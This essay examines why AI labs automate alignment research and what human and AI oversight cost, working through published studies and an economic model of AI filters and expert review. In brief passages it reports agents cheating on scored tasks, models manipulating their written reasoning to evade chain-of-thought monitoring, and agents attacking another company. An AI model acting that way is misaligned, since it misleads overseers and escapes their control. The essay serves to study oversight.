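# Why AI labs automate safety research, and what human and AI oversight cost

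## What is being automated, and what oversight means

Alignment research studies how to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Automated alignment research is the use of AI agents to do this work. An agent here is a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It writes and runs code, searches the literature, starts training runs and reads the results. Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the Claude and GPT models, both use such agents in their own research. An automated research pipeline is a setup in which agents carry out several linked steps of a project.

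One argument for building these pipelines is that people who can judge alignment research are few and expensive, while a company can buy AI checking by the hour and copy the checker at will. Whether AI oversight is good value depends on what the AI checks and how much work a person still has to do afterwards.

OpenAI has planned to automate alignment research since at least 2022. Its *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes a method that began with human labels, in which people compared a model's answers and the company trained the model on their preferences. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, took about 20,000 hours of such feedback. Under the same plan, models would help people find flaws in AI output and later do alignment research themselves. AI feedback, in which a model's judgement replaces the human label, put part of this plan into practice. In 2023 OpenAI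 gave a new "Superalignment" team four years to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI by building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher. The team's co-lead, Jan Leike, explained the plan in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team has since collapsed, but the goal remains. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction.

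### One project from start to finish

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten known faults in small language models, mostly one at a time. One fault was deception, which they define as a model stating, when pressured, something it privately knows to be false.

People chose the problem, looking for faults that researchers had already studied widely and that a model in public use might plausibly show. An agent could take over some of this work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. That is a narrower task than deciding which fault deserves a month's work.

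Next came the measure. For each fault the researchers assembled three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule) and asked how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved on each:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and the optimum is the highest possible score. A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on another scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would be one third. Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents and added tests of general ability, so that no agent could win by damaging the model. Scoring is already partly automated, since a language model grades the free-form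 answers in some of the tests. Cotton-Barratt (2026), however, says in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and he expects agents to automate the rest of it sooner.

The agents took over from here. Four of them read the literature and wrote a shared survey. Five more, which Chen and colleagues call automated alignment researchers (AARs), then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of everyone's results, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote a short paper on its top choice before testing it. The system froze the paper so the agent could not later change its reasoning to fit the results. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, read the score, and started again in a fresh session, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A typical search produced roughly 150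 scored methods, far more than a person would try in two days.

AI also did most of the checking, applying rules that people had designed. Before any training, a monitor (another instance of the same Claude model) read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or a stronger model's answers. Another monitor compared the code with the short paper. After training, a separate evaluator scored the model and disqualified it if its general abilities had clearly fallen. The leading methods were then tested on the hidden benchmark, on a larger model, and with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations.

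Someone still has to decide whether to use the result, and a good score only partly settles that. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports an earlier Anthropic experiment with AARs. The team then tried one of the top-performing methods on the company's production training system, and the gain was half a point, within the noise. They reasonably suspect that the problem was how they adapted the method, but somebody had to run the trial and interpret it.

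The decision is much larger for a whole model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the judgement behind it an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. In the paper's sketch of early automation, people put these assessments together. In the later stage, agents increasingly do so, and the human role becomes more like that of a funding body reading the results of a grant.

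### Who supervises whom

In the deception project, Claude Opus 4.8 was both a researcher and a monitor. As a researcher it invented training methods, and as a monitor it read code and rejected methods that broke the rules. People often call both "automated safety work", but the distinction matters because a model can be good at spotting forbidden data in a program and poor at judging which experiments are worth running.

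AI that supervises other AI grades answers, audits models and monitors agents while they work. This practice is older than automated safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to monitor other models' written reasoning and to spot attempted misuse before coding agents became popular in late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Cotton-Barratt puts auditing, monitoring and AI feedback under "direct alignment work". He treats this as engineering, which aims to make a particular system better aligned, while research aims to find out what would make systems better aligned in general. Supervision and research can overlap, for instance when an agent's research project is to design a better monitor.

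Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A person can approve outputs without doing either. Anthropic rates its internal work on a scale in which AI "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this definition does not require the human to understand the outputs.

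Chan and colleagues also distinguish the oversight a research process needs from the oversight it gets, and call the difference the oversight gap. Automation can narrow this gap because agents leave extensive logs and can be monitored constantly, and AI tools might check their work more cheaply than people would. But it can also widen the gap because agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day, all of which should be checked.

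Bodkin and colleagues quote two meanings of "scalable oversight", the usual name for research on this problem. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making effective use of limited human supervision, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Cheap AI checkers fairly directly address the shortage of human supervision, but they help with the second problem only if someone can tell when the checkers are wrong.

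### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Wen and colleagues call a task outcome-gradable when a program can score the result against an agreed measure. Their example is weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels some data, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researcher tries to get the strong model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. The measure is "performance gap recovered". If the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels, then a method that brings it to 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Anyone with the answer key can compute this in seconds. Agents can still cheat on such tasks, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study.

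A hard-to-supervise task has no answer key, and Bowkis and colleagues add the condition that human judgement of the result is systematically flawed. Many tasks that lack a precise rule are still easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses reliably.

Weighing the evidence that a new model is safe is different. In one example, an agent has produced ten papers, each suggesting that its successor is not scheming. If each paper alone should halve the odds of scheming, ten independent papers would cut them by a factor of about a thousand. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is false, they may not reduce the odds at all. A reviewer could find no mistake in any of the papers and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Nor can the developer simply release the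 model to find out, since the assessment is meant to prevent the release of an unsafe model.

Most real projects contain both sorts of task. In automated red-teaming, one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The agent doing this runs tests, but Bowkis and colleagues note that it also decides which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

### Making work and verifying it

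Inventing a method requires searching through candidates, most of which fail, whereas a verifier needs to check only the one that survived. OpenAI's 2022 plan relied on this asymmetry. OpenAI believed that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", and so expected human researchers to move from producing research to reviewing it.

Leike, one of those authors, gives the fullest defence in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12, so writing takes about 80 times as much effort as reviewing. Yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees choosing at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions at a conference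 that accepts a quarter of submissions. Reviewers who agree can also both be wrong.

Leike himself lists exceptions. For example, it is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours. Similarly, a reviewer who suspects that a program contains a hidden trap cannot safely run it to see what happens, and may find it easier to rewrite the program than to find the trap. The cost of verification therefore depends heavily on the task and on whether the author might be hiding something, as well as on the checker's hourly rate.

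The AAR experiments give some support to the idea that research is easier to check than to produce. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. But the task had a score, and they expect that agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers optimise them for outcomes alone.

When work is too hard to judge directly, a reviewer can look at how it was produced. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI and the way its developers made it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. Relying on the process is difficult because whether an AI can be trusted is the sort of question alignment research was supposed to answer. Reviewers can also test the work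 empirically, but *Automation collapse*, by Geoffrey Irving and co-authors, argues that humans would then still have to do the work of assuring safety, much as they would for a method written by humans.

Even if each item takes little effort to check, the total effort rises as items multiply. Bodkin and colleagues think the quantity of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding. Ordinary software work already shows signs of this. At Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

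### What can count as evidence

Companies' stated reasons for automating safety research show which premises they rely on but don't prove them, and a company that sells AI agents benefits when people accept those premises. Admissions against that interest deserve more weight, such as the warning in OpenAI's 2022 plan that using AI to help with evaluation could amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the AI assistant.

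Chen and colleagues estimate that running an AAR costs roughly $4 an hour in model fees, compared with the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. But an agent may not do the same work in an hour as a person, and the figures leave out the human time spent building the benchmarks. A cost model can show what would have to be true for AI oversight to be worth its cost, but its inputs must come from other sources.

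Some experiments compare people, agents, and people working with agents on the same task. Chan and colleagues caution that benchmark tasks lack the ambiguous goals, long timescales and messy feedback of real research, and that the result depends on how skilled the human participants were. The rules for each side also affect the result. Chen and colleagues gave each human idea a single attempt but let the agents revise theirs for two days, so the researchers decline to call their study a direct comparison.

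Only internal records show what happens in daily practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is one such internal record. Its best-known figure, reported by Fortune (2026), is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. This measures effort but not the value of the work. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither company's published metrics cover whether staff understand the work, and the companies choose what to publish.

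An incident, such as an agent evading its monitors, proves that a failure can happen and may show how long it went unnoticed. Incidents are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because unnoticed failures are never recorded and better monitoring raises the count. Case studies are similarly limited, as the failed transfer to Anthropic's production system shows only where one method got stuck.

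Chan and colleagues propose a measurement that would address the question more directly than most of these. A company would find the defects in AI-generated code and analyses, then compare the defect rates of pieces that had received different amounts of oversight. They expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies.

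## The reasons labs give for automating safety work

OpenAI first published a case for automating alignment research in its 2022 plan, which aimed to build an AI system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems". The company expected more advanced models to bring unforeseen problems, so it doubted that researchers would find one fundamental solution that scaled. According to The Decoder, OpenAI thought it more pragmatic to build systems that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Its case had little to do with cost.

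A year later Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the leaders of the Superalignment team, gave a different reason. They wrote that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us" (quoted in Transformer).

By 2026 the labs had added more reasons. Anthropic cites a shortage of researchers and the need to keep up with AI that helps build its successors. OpenAI also mentions cheaper intelligence and defence against dangerous AI. Some of these are reasons to want safety research in particular, while others would appeal to any company that wanted faster research. The labs often give both kinds in the same document.

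### Too few researchers

The first reason Wen and colleagues give is a shortage of people. They have far more promising directions for alignment research than researchers to pursue them, and time spent on well-defined problems leaves less for the vaguer, riskier ideas that most need human judgement. They therefore want agents to take over the well-defined problems. Agents are also easier and cheaper to add than people, and the team suggests that thousands working in parallel could in principle do months of human research in hours.

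The field is small. Transformer estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced GPT-1 in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. But the shortage also depends on where companies assign their staff, and most AI research goes into making systems faster, smarter and cheaper. A lab could move some of those researchers and processors to safety, although good engineers would need time to become good alignment researchers. Almost any research group could also complain that it has more ideas than staff, and OpenAI describes ordinary model development as labour-intensive in much the same way.

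Copies of an agent are a poor substitute for a larger field of researchers if they all pursue the same ideas. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's public summary of its study, reports that nine AARs quickly settled on similar methods when Anthropic didn't point them in different directions. They still recovered almost three times as much of the performance gap as the human baseline, but they made much less progress than when people gave each agent its own starting point, even a deliberately vague one.

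Automation would not end the shortage of experts. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting (learning tricks that work only on those tests). For now, the same few experts design these evaluations.

### Keeping pace with capabilities research

When it published its second AAR study, on the ten alignment faults, Anthropic wrote that automating alignment research matters more as AI begins to build itself, because it lets safety research "keep pace". Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives the fullest version of this argument in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*

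Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, capable AI systems help developers build more capable ones. In the second, AI systems that people can use safely help them handle the next ones safely. If the first loop runs on fast, plentiful AI labour while the second depends on slow, scarce human labour, people will probably run out of time, unless making AI safe needs little work or developers hold capabilities back, which he calls capability restraint. He doubts that the world will manage much restraint, such as a sustained global pause, so he thinks much depends on whether people can safely automate alignment research.

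Suppose a new model takes two years to build and two years to make safe, and both kinds of work start together. If agents cut the building time to six months, the safety work finishes eighteen months after the model does. The lab can either speed up the safety work or wait for it to finish. The argument that labs should automate safety work to keep pace therefore holds only if waiting is too difficult or too dangerous.

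Automating both kinds of work may not close the gap either. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing according to which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If agents do a share p of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed, then

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

Suppose, for illustration, that agents could do 95% of capabilities research but only 80% of safety research. Capabilities research could then become up to 20 times faster, and safety research up to five times faster. Anthropic gives a reason to expect that agents could do less of the safety work. In its summary of the first AAR study, it writes that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often requires solving "fuzzier" problems, which are harder to verify. Agents could therefore speed up both kinds of research and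 still leave safety further behind.

Carlsmith's partial answer is that difficulty in judging results also slows the automation of capabilities research, and companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. He would also start with the alignment research that experiments can test, and use much of it to improve the methods for judging the rest. But he worries that help from other fields might come too late, after AI progress had become very fast.

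Of the labs' reasons, keeping pace is the most clearly about safety, because a company indifferent to safety would not mind if safety research fell behind. The reason is awkward, though, because the companies giving it are also speeding up the research that safety has to keep up with.

### Judging work that people cannot judge

Anthropic gives an example of the problem that worried Leike and Sutskever. If models wrote millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow, it could be very hard to tell whether the models were acting as intended. This is a good reason to want AI help with oversight, but a weaker reason to hand over the research as well, because people who cannot judge a model's code may be no better at judging its alignment papers.

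Transformer reports that Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, does not think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He hopes to start by building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, which he thinks would be much easier.

Carlsmith calls such a system an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from Leike and which refers to the minimum viable product that a start-up builds first. He argues that an MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and use it to help with the rest. They might also be able to build an MVP even if they could not build an aligned superintelligence directly. People could continue to supervise under this plan, evaluating the research as it appeared and stepping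 in only when they found a problem.

The plan still requires people to know that they can trust the MVP. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in chatbots and limited assistants is very little evidence about systems that are much more capable and independent. Leike similarly conceded in January that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet.

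Google DeepMind concentrates on helping the overseer. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team's research on "amplified oversight", which is meant to let weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Most of this effort goes into debate, where AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers to a judge. One difficulty is that a dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard pieces, so that the opponent cannot tell which piece contains the flaw. The team has published a version in which the opponent instead assigns probabilities to the claims, and the dishonest debater must say which probability is unreasonable.

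AI help can also mislead human reviewers. In DeepMind's work on checking facts in AI output, evidence gathered by an AI helped human raters a lot. But showing them more, such as the AI's reasoning and confidence, could make them trust the AI too much and lower their overall accuracy.

DeepMind's stated interest in automated research itself is less clear. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* lists a group there for automated alignment research, but the safety team's leaders write more about oversight, monitoring and aligning current models. They do want to prepare for the possibility that Gemini models will soon drive AI research directly, and give this as a reason to align those models now. Farquhar and Shah (2026) add in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that alignment is the only potentially scalable approach they know of, so they plan to keep investing in amplified oversight.

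### Lower cost and one agent for all research

The labs use "lower cost" in two senses. Wen and colleagues are referring to the cost of running an agent, which was about $22 an hour in their experiment. OpenAI means that automated research could make advanced intelligence cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit. Either kind of saving would attract a company with no interest in safety. An agent that makes safety experiments cheaper will usually make capabilities experiments cheaper too, and the savings help safety only if the lab spends some of them on safety work.

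The price Wen and colleagues report also covers the research but not human checking. Anthropic still wants people to inspect both the results and methods of automated researchers.

OpenAI presents the overlap between safety and capabilities research as an advantage, writing in *Research acceleration* that "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". This is plausible, since both jobs involve reading papers, writing training code and running experiments. But Leike thought in 2022 that because empirical alignment researchers and ordinary machine-learning researchers spend their time in similar ways, AI systems might already be automating machine learning by the time they contributed much to alignment.

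OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), sees an even closer connection, writing in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment has generally come together with progress in AI. His examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants, and chain-of-thought monitoring, or checking the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Monitoring of this kind became possible only once models reasoned this way. He also thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training soon, at least without help from more powerful AI.

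The two examples are fair, but if almost any advance might eventually help alignment, a lab can defend almost any advance on safety grounds, and the argument doesn't help it decide how to divide its budget. Pachocki does mention one actual choice. He says OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but doesn't prioritize this because it feels such urgency about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. Because he names both reasons, an outsider cannot tell which one led to the decision.

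### Staying at the frontier

Pachocki openly gives a competitive motive. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He compares this to the company's decision, around 2017, to seek far more computing power than it had planned for, which it also saw as the only way to be at the frontier and to influence the effects of artificial general intelligence. Hoping to influence those effects connects the competitive motive to safety, but a company with no alignment team would also want to stay at the frontier.

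He distinguishes what OpenAI is doing from what he thinks the whole research community should do. He does not endorse greatly accelerating deep learning research as the right collective choice, especially in the short term. Each company may want everyone to slow down but not want to slow down alone.

Similarly, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It argues that a pause by one lab would mostly change who is in front, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The main difficulty is verification. Anthropic points out that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

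A lot of money is also at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public just as it published this argument. Tom's Hardware remarked that the company was saying AI might need a pause while teaching its own AI to build itself. Neither fact shows that Anthropic is insincere, but a company that cared only about revenue would also automate its research, so the decision to automate is weak evidence of concern for safety.

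### Promises and resources

A lab's spending on safety is better evidence of its priorities than the reasons it gives. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Outsiders could, at least in principle, check whether it kept that promise.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Later that month Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team's allocation never came close to 20%. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution, but this one fits what Leike wrote.

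The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds more. OpenAI did not specify how much the team would get each year.

OpenAI's 2026 commitments contain no such number. The company promises to slow or stop the development of systems that it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and it paused some training that summer after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In its published figures, OpenAI sorts its agents' work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and does not separate safety research from the rest. For example, an agent that builds a test for deception and an agent that builds a faster training program would both count under "build".

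In August, OpenAI introduced safety rules that limited work on Astra, its most capable model, to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the processors allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that its researchers will naturally put restricted computing power to other uses. Some of the reallocated computing power may have gone to safety work, but restricting one model evidently does not by itself give safety researchers more of it.

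Carlsmith thinks one of the main ways the plan could fail is that a developer builds an alignment MVP but doesn't give it enough time, computing power or staff to solve the problem. He has no clever solution, and thinks developers simply have to commit these resources.

### Whether the safety argument excuses a race

Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is defence. He thinks the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

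Pachocki wants defences against AI that other people will build or misuse. Those defences are valuable if that AI is coming anyway, so the argument is not, strictly speaking, circular. But every leading lab can make the same argument, and each lab's progress then adds to the danger that the others cite. Pachocki seems aware of this. He warns against treating the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness, and he wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

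Bowkis and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if every lab is sincere and no agent deliberately sabotages its work. They argue that automated alignment research could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments", and that a developer might then unknowingly release a misaligned system. If they are right, automation could be worse than late safety research, because a lab can at least see when its research is unfinished.

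The usual reply is that safety work done only by people would fall behind anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that AI companies fear humanity will get "left in the dust" unless they hand safety work to AI. This is a strong reply to anyone who would automate capabilities research but not safety research, though it does not answer those who would slow both. Carlsmith does not use it against them. He calls capability restraint extremely important, and his list of the practical risks of relying on AI for safety includes people misusing the idea, becoming complacent or losing interest in restraint.

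OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet worked out a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems. It also says that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought, which has been its main way of checking how they behave in new situations. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. If he is right, hiring more researchers or running more copies of AI researchers will help only as far as someone can still check their work.

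## The economic argument, worked through

The argument that AI oversight is good value has four steps:

1. Expert reviewers are scarce, and it takes years to train more of them.
2. A lab can copy an agent at will, run the copies in parallel and pay for them by the hour.
3. An hour of an agent's time costs much less than an hour of an expert's time.
4. A lab with a fixed budget therefore gets more research, and more checking of research, by paying for agents.

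The claims about supply are well supported. Transformer estimates that the number of safety researchers grew sixfold from 2018 to 2025, or roughly 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Publications*, a running list of findings from a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that computing capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year.

The last step is the weak one because a lab wants research it can rely on, and an hour of agent time may produce none.

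### What the published prices include

Wen and colleagues divided about $18,000 of computing and API calls by 800 hours of agent time to get $22 an hour. API calls are requests to a model, billed by the amount of text it reads and writes. The $22 covers the agents' own work and the processors on which they trained small models. It leaves out the human effort of building the test data and making it hard to cheat on, which the team calls substantial. It also leaves out the many development runs the team used to learn how to set up the agents.

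Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour for their later study covers only API inference, the charge for running the agent's own model. It excludes training time on the H200, a high-end Nvidia processor, and the human work on the benchmarks. It also excludes the AI monitors, one of which afterwards searched the full record of each agent's work for cheating. The drop from $22 in April 2026 to $4 in August therefore does not mean that automated research became 80% cheaper in four months.

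Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. That rate leaves out the cost of recruitment, management and years of prior training, and it may understate what an hour of a lab's own staff time is worth to the lab. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI. Over a 2,000-hour working year, $14 million is $7,000 an hour. An hour of reviewing is worth far less than that, since most of the revenue would continue if one employee left. But a lab might reasonably pay much more than $150 to free an hour of a good researcher's time. Valuing researchers' time more highly strengthens the case for delegating work to agents, but it also makes human review more expensive.

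### Comparing whole bills

Two of Wen's team spent seven days tuning the human baseline. If they worked eight-hour days and their time cost $150 an hour, the bill was

2 people × 7 days × 8 hours × $150 = $16,800

The agents cost about $18,000. An hour of agent time cost about a seventh as much as a human hour, but the agents worked about seven times as many hours. The human total leaves out the cost of the processors the two people used, so the real difference could be even smaller, or reversed.

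Anthropic got more search per week for its money and a much better score, but it did not spend less. Nine agents worked 800 hours in under five days. Two people would have needed ten working weeks to work the same hours, at a cost of $120,000. If safety research has to keep pace with capabilities research, the time saved may matter more than the money.

The August study looks cheaper for the agents. If every agent and all 28 human researchers had used the whole of their allotted time, the bills would have been

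10 faults × 5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $9,600

28 people × 8 hours × $150 = $33,600

The people proposed ideas for only seven of the ten faults, so a fairer upper limit on the agents' cost is $6,720. Training roughly 150 methods for each of these faults, at half an hour per method, takes about 525 hours of processor time, which adds $1,575 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Even with this included, the agents cost about a quarter as much as the people.

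The remaining gap of about $25,000 would pay for 169 hours of expert time. A team could easily spend that long choosing and validating benchmarks for seven faults. In this study, the researchers scored the human ideas on the benchmarks too. In general, though, agents depend on benchmarks more, since a person can make some progress on a problem without a score. The cost also recurs, because Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks have to be curated again for each model as the tasks become too easy.

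### The cost of an accepted result

A more useful unit than the hour is the accepted result, a piece of work that someone has checked and is willing to use:

cost per accepted result = (generation + review) / share accepted

Generation is the cost of producing one attempt, and review is the cost of checking it. Dividing by the share of attempts accepted spreads the cost of the failed attempts over the successful ones.

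Suppose an attempt uses $8 of agent time, an expert reviews it for an hour at $150, and one attempt in five is good enough to accept. Each accepted result then costs ($8 + $150) / 0.2 = $790. The $8 is about right for the August study, which spent $9,600 on about 1,500 scored methods, or $6.40 each, plus $1.50 for half an hour of processor time. The review time and the success rate are guesses.

Agent time makes up only $40 of the $790. If agents were free, an accepted result would still cost $750, because the expert would still read five attempts to find a good one.

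Suppose the lab adds an AI filter that costs $2 per attempt and passes a quarter of the attempts, including every good one. The expert reads only what passes, so the average cost of human review falls from $150 to $37.50 per attempt. An accepted result then costs ($8 + $2 + $37.50) / 0.2 = $237.50, 70% less than without the filter.

Real filters also reject some good work. If the filter still passed a quarter of the attempts but rejected a quarter of the good ones, an accepted result would cost about $317. The lab can afford to lose some good attempts because attempts are cheap.

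| Arrangement | Cost per attempt | Share accepted | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reads every attempt | $158.00 | 20% | $790.00 |
| Expert reads every attempt, agents are free | $150.00 | 20% | $750.00 |
| AI filter, then expert | $47.50 | 20% | $237.50 |
| AI filter that loses a quarter of good attempts, then expert | $47.50 | 15% | $316.67 |

In this example, cheap AI checking saves far more than cheap AI research does. This is the strongest form of the economic argument, but it depends on the filter being good.

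On an outcome-gradable task, the lab can use the score for most of the filtering. In a search like those in the August study, 150 attempts at $8 each cost $1,200, and the lab picks the method with the best score. An expert could then spend an eight-hour day examining that method for another $1,200. Having an expert review all 150 methods for an hour each would cost $22,500. A hard-to-supervise task has no such score, so the lab must either pay for those reviews or trust an AI to choose.

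### When missed errors cancel the saving

A wrong result that gets through review can cost far more than the review did. The comparison should therefore include the expected loss:

full cost = cost per accepted result + (chance that it is wrong × loss if it is wrong)

The filter in the example saves $552.50 per accepted result. If it also makes an accepted result one percentage point more likely to be wrong, the filter loses money overall when an error costs more than $552.50 / 0.01 = $55,250. That threshold is $552,500 if the increase is a tenth of a percentage point, and $11,050 if it is five points.

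A false lead that wastes a week for three researchers costs about $18,000 in pay, much less than the $55,250 threshold. A flaw that spoils a large training run or leads a company to release an unsafe model could cost far more than the threshold. The same filter can therefore save money when used to choose which small experiments to follow up, but lose much more than it saves when used to decide whether a model is safe.

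A filter that only removes bad attempts cannot by itself make accepted work worse, but the way people and agents respond to it can. An expert who knows that an AI has already approved something may read it less carefully, and Google DeepMind found that AI reasoning and confidence could make human raters too trusting. If a lab trains agents to pass the filter, they may produce flawed work that passes it and also looks right to the expert. A second AI filter helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

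The lab could also drop the expert and use everything the filter passes. In the example, one in five of those results is bad. A $150 review that always caught the bad ones would prevent 0.2 errors on average, so it would be worth paying for if an error costs more than $150 / 0.2 = $750. Very few errors in safety research cost so little. The review becomes poor value only if the filter is much better than this one, or if the expert also misses most of the errors the filter lets through.

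All these calculations depend on error rates, which are hard to measure. To find out whether its filter has raised the share of wrong results from 2% to 3%, a lab would need to re-examine about 3,800 accepted results from each arrangement (at 5% significance and 80% power). At an hour per result, that takes about $1.15 million of expert time. The re-examination would still miss any error that a careful expert cannot see. The lab could spend less by checking only samples of its most consequential work, but it would then detect only larger differences.

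Most labs will therefore have a good idea of how much AI review saves them but not of how many errors it adds.

### Work that people cannot hand over

Amdahl's law also limits a single project. If people still have to do 20% of the work and agents do the other 80% at s times human speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / s)

Agents that are 10 times as fast make the project 3.6 times as fast, and agents that are 100 times as fast make it 4.8 times as fast, close to the fivefold limit. The project's cost also has a minimum. A project that takes people 100 hours costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. If people still do 20 of those hours, the lab pays them $3,000, however cheap the agents become.

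The formula assumes that the human share stays the same size, but that share grows when there are many agents, because someone has to check each new attempt. Ten experts who each spend 30 hours a week on hour-long reviews can check 300 attempts a week. An attempt that uses $8 of agent time at $4 an hour takes two hours, so an agent running day and night makes 84 attempts a week. Four agents are therefore enough to keep all ten experts busy, or about 14 with the filter from the earlier example.

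At the same rate, a thousand agents, fewer than Wen and colleagues imagine, would make 84,000 attempts a week. The filter would pass 21,000 of them, but the experts can read only 300 a week. To stay within that limit, the filter could pass at most one attempt in 280, although 56 in every 280 would be good. The lab could throw away most of the good work or use most of it without human review. It could also ask the agents for fewer, better results, but then it would need fewer agents.

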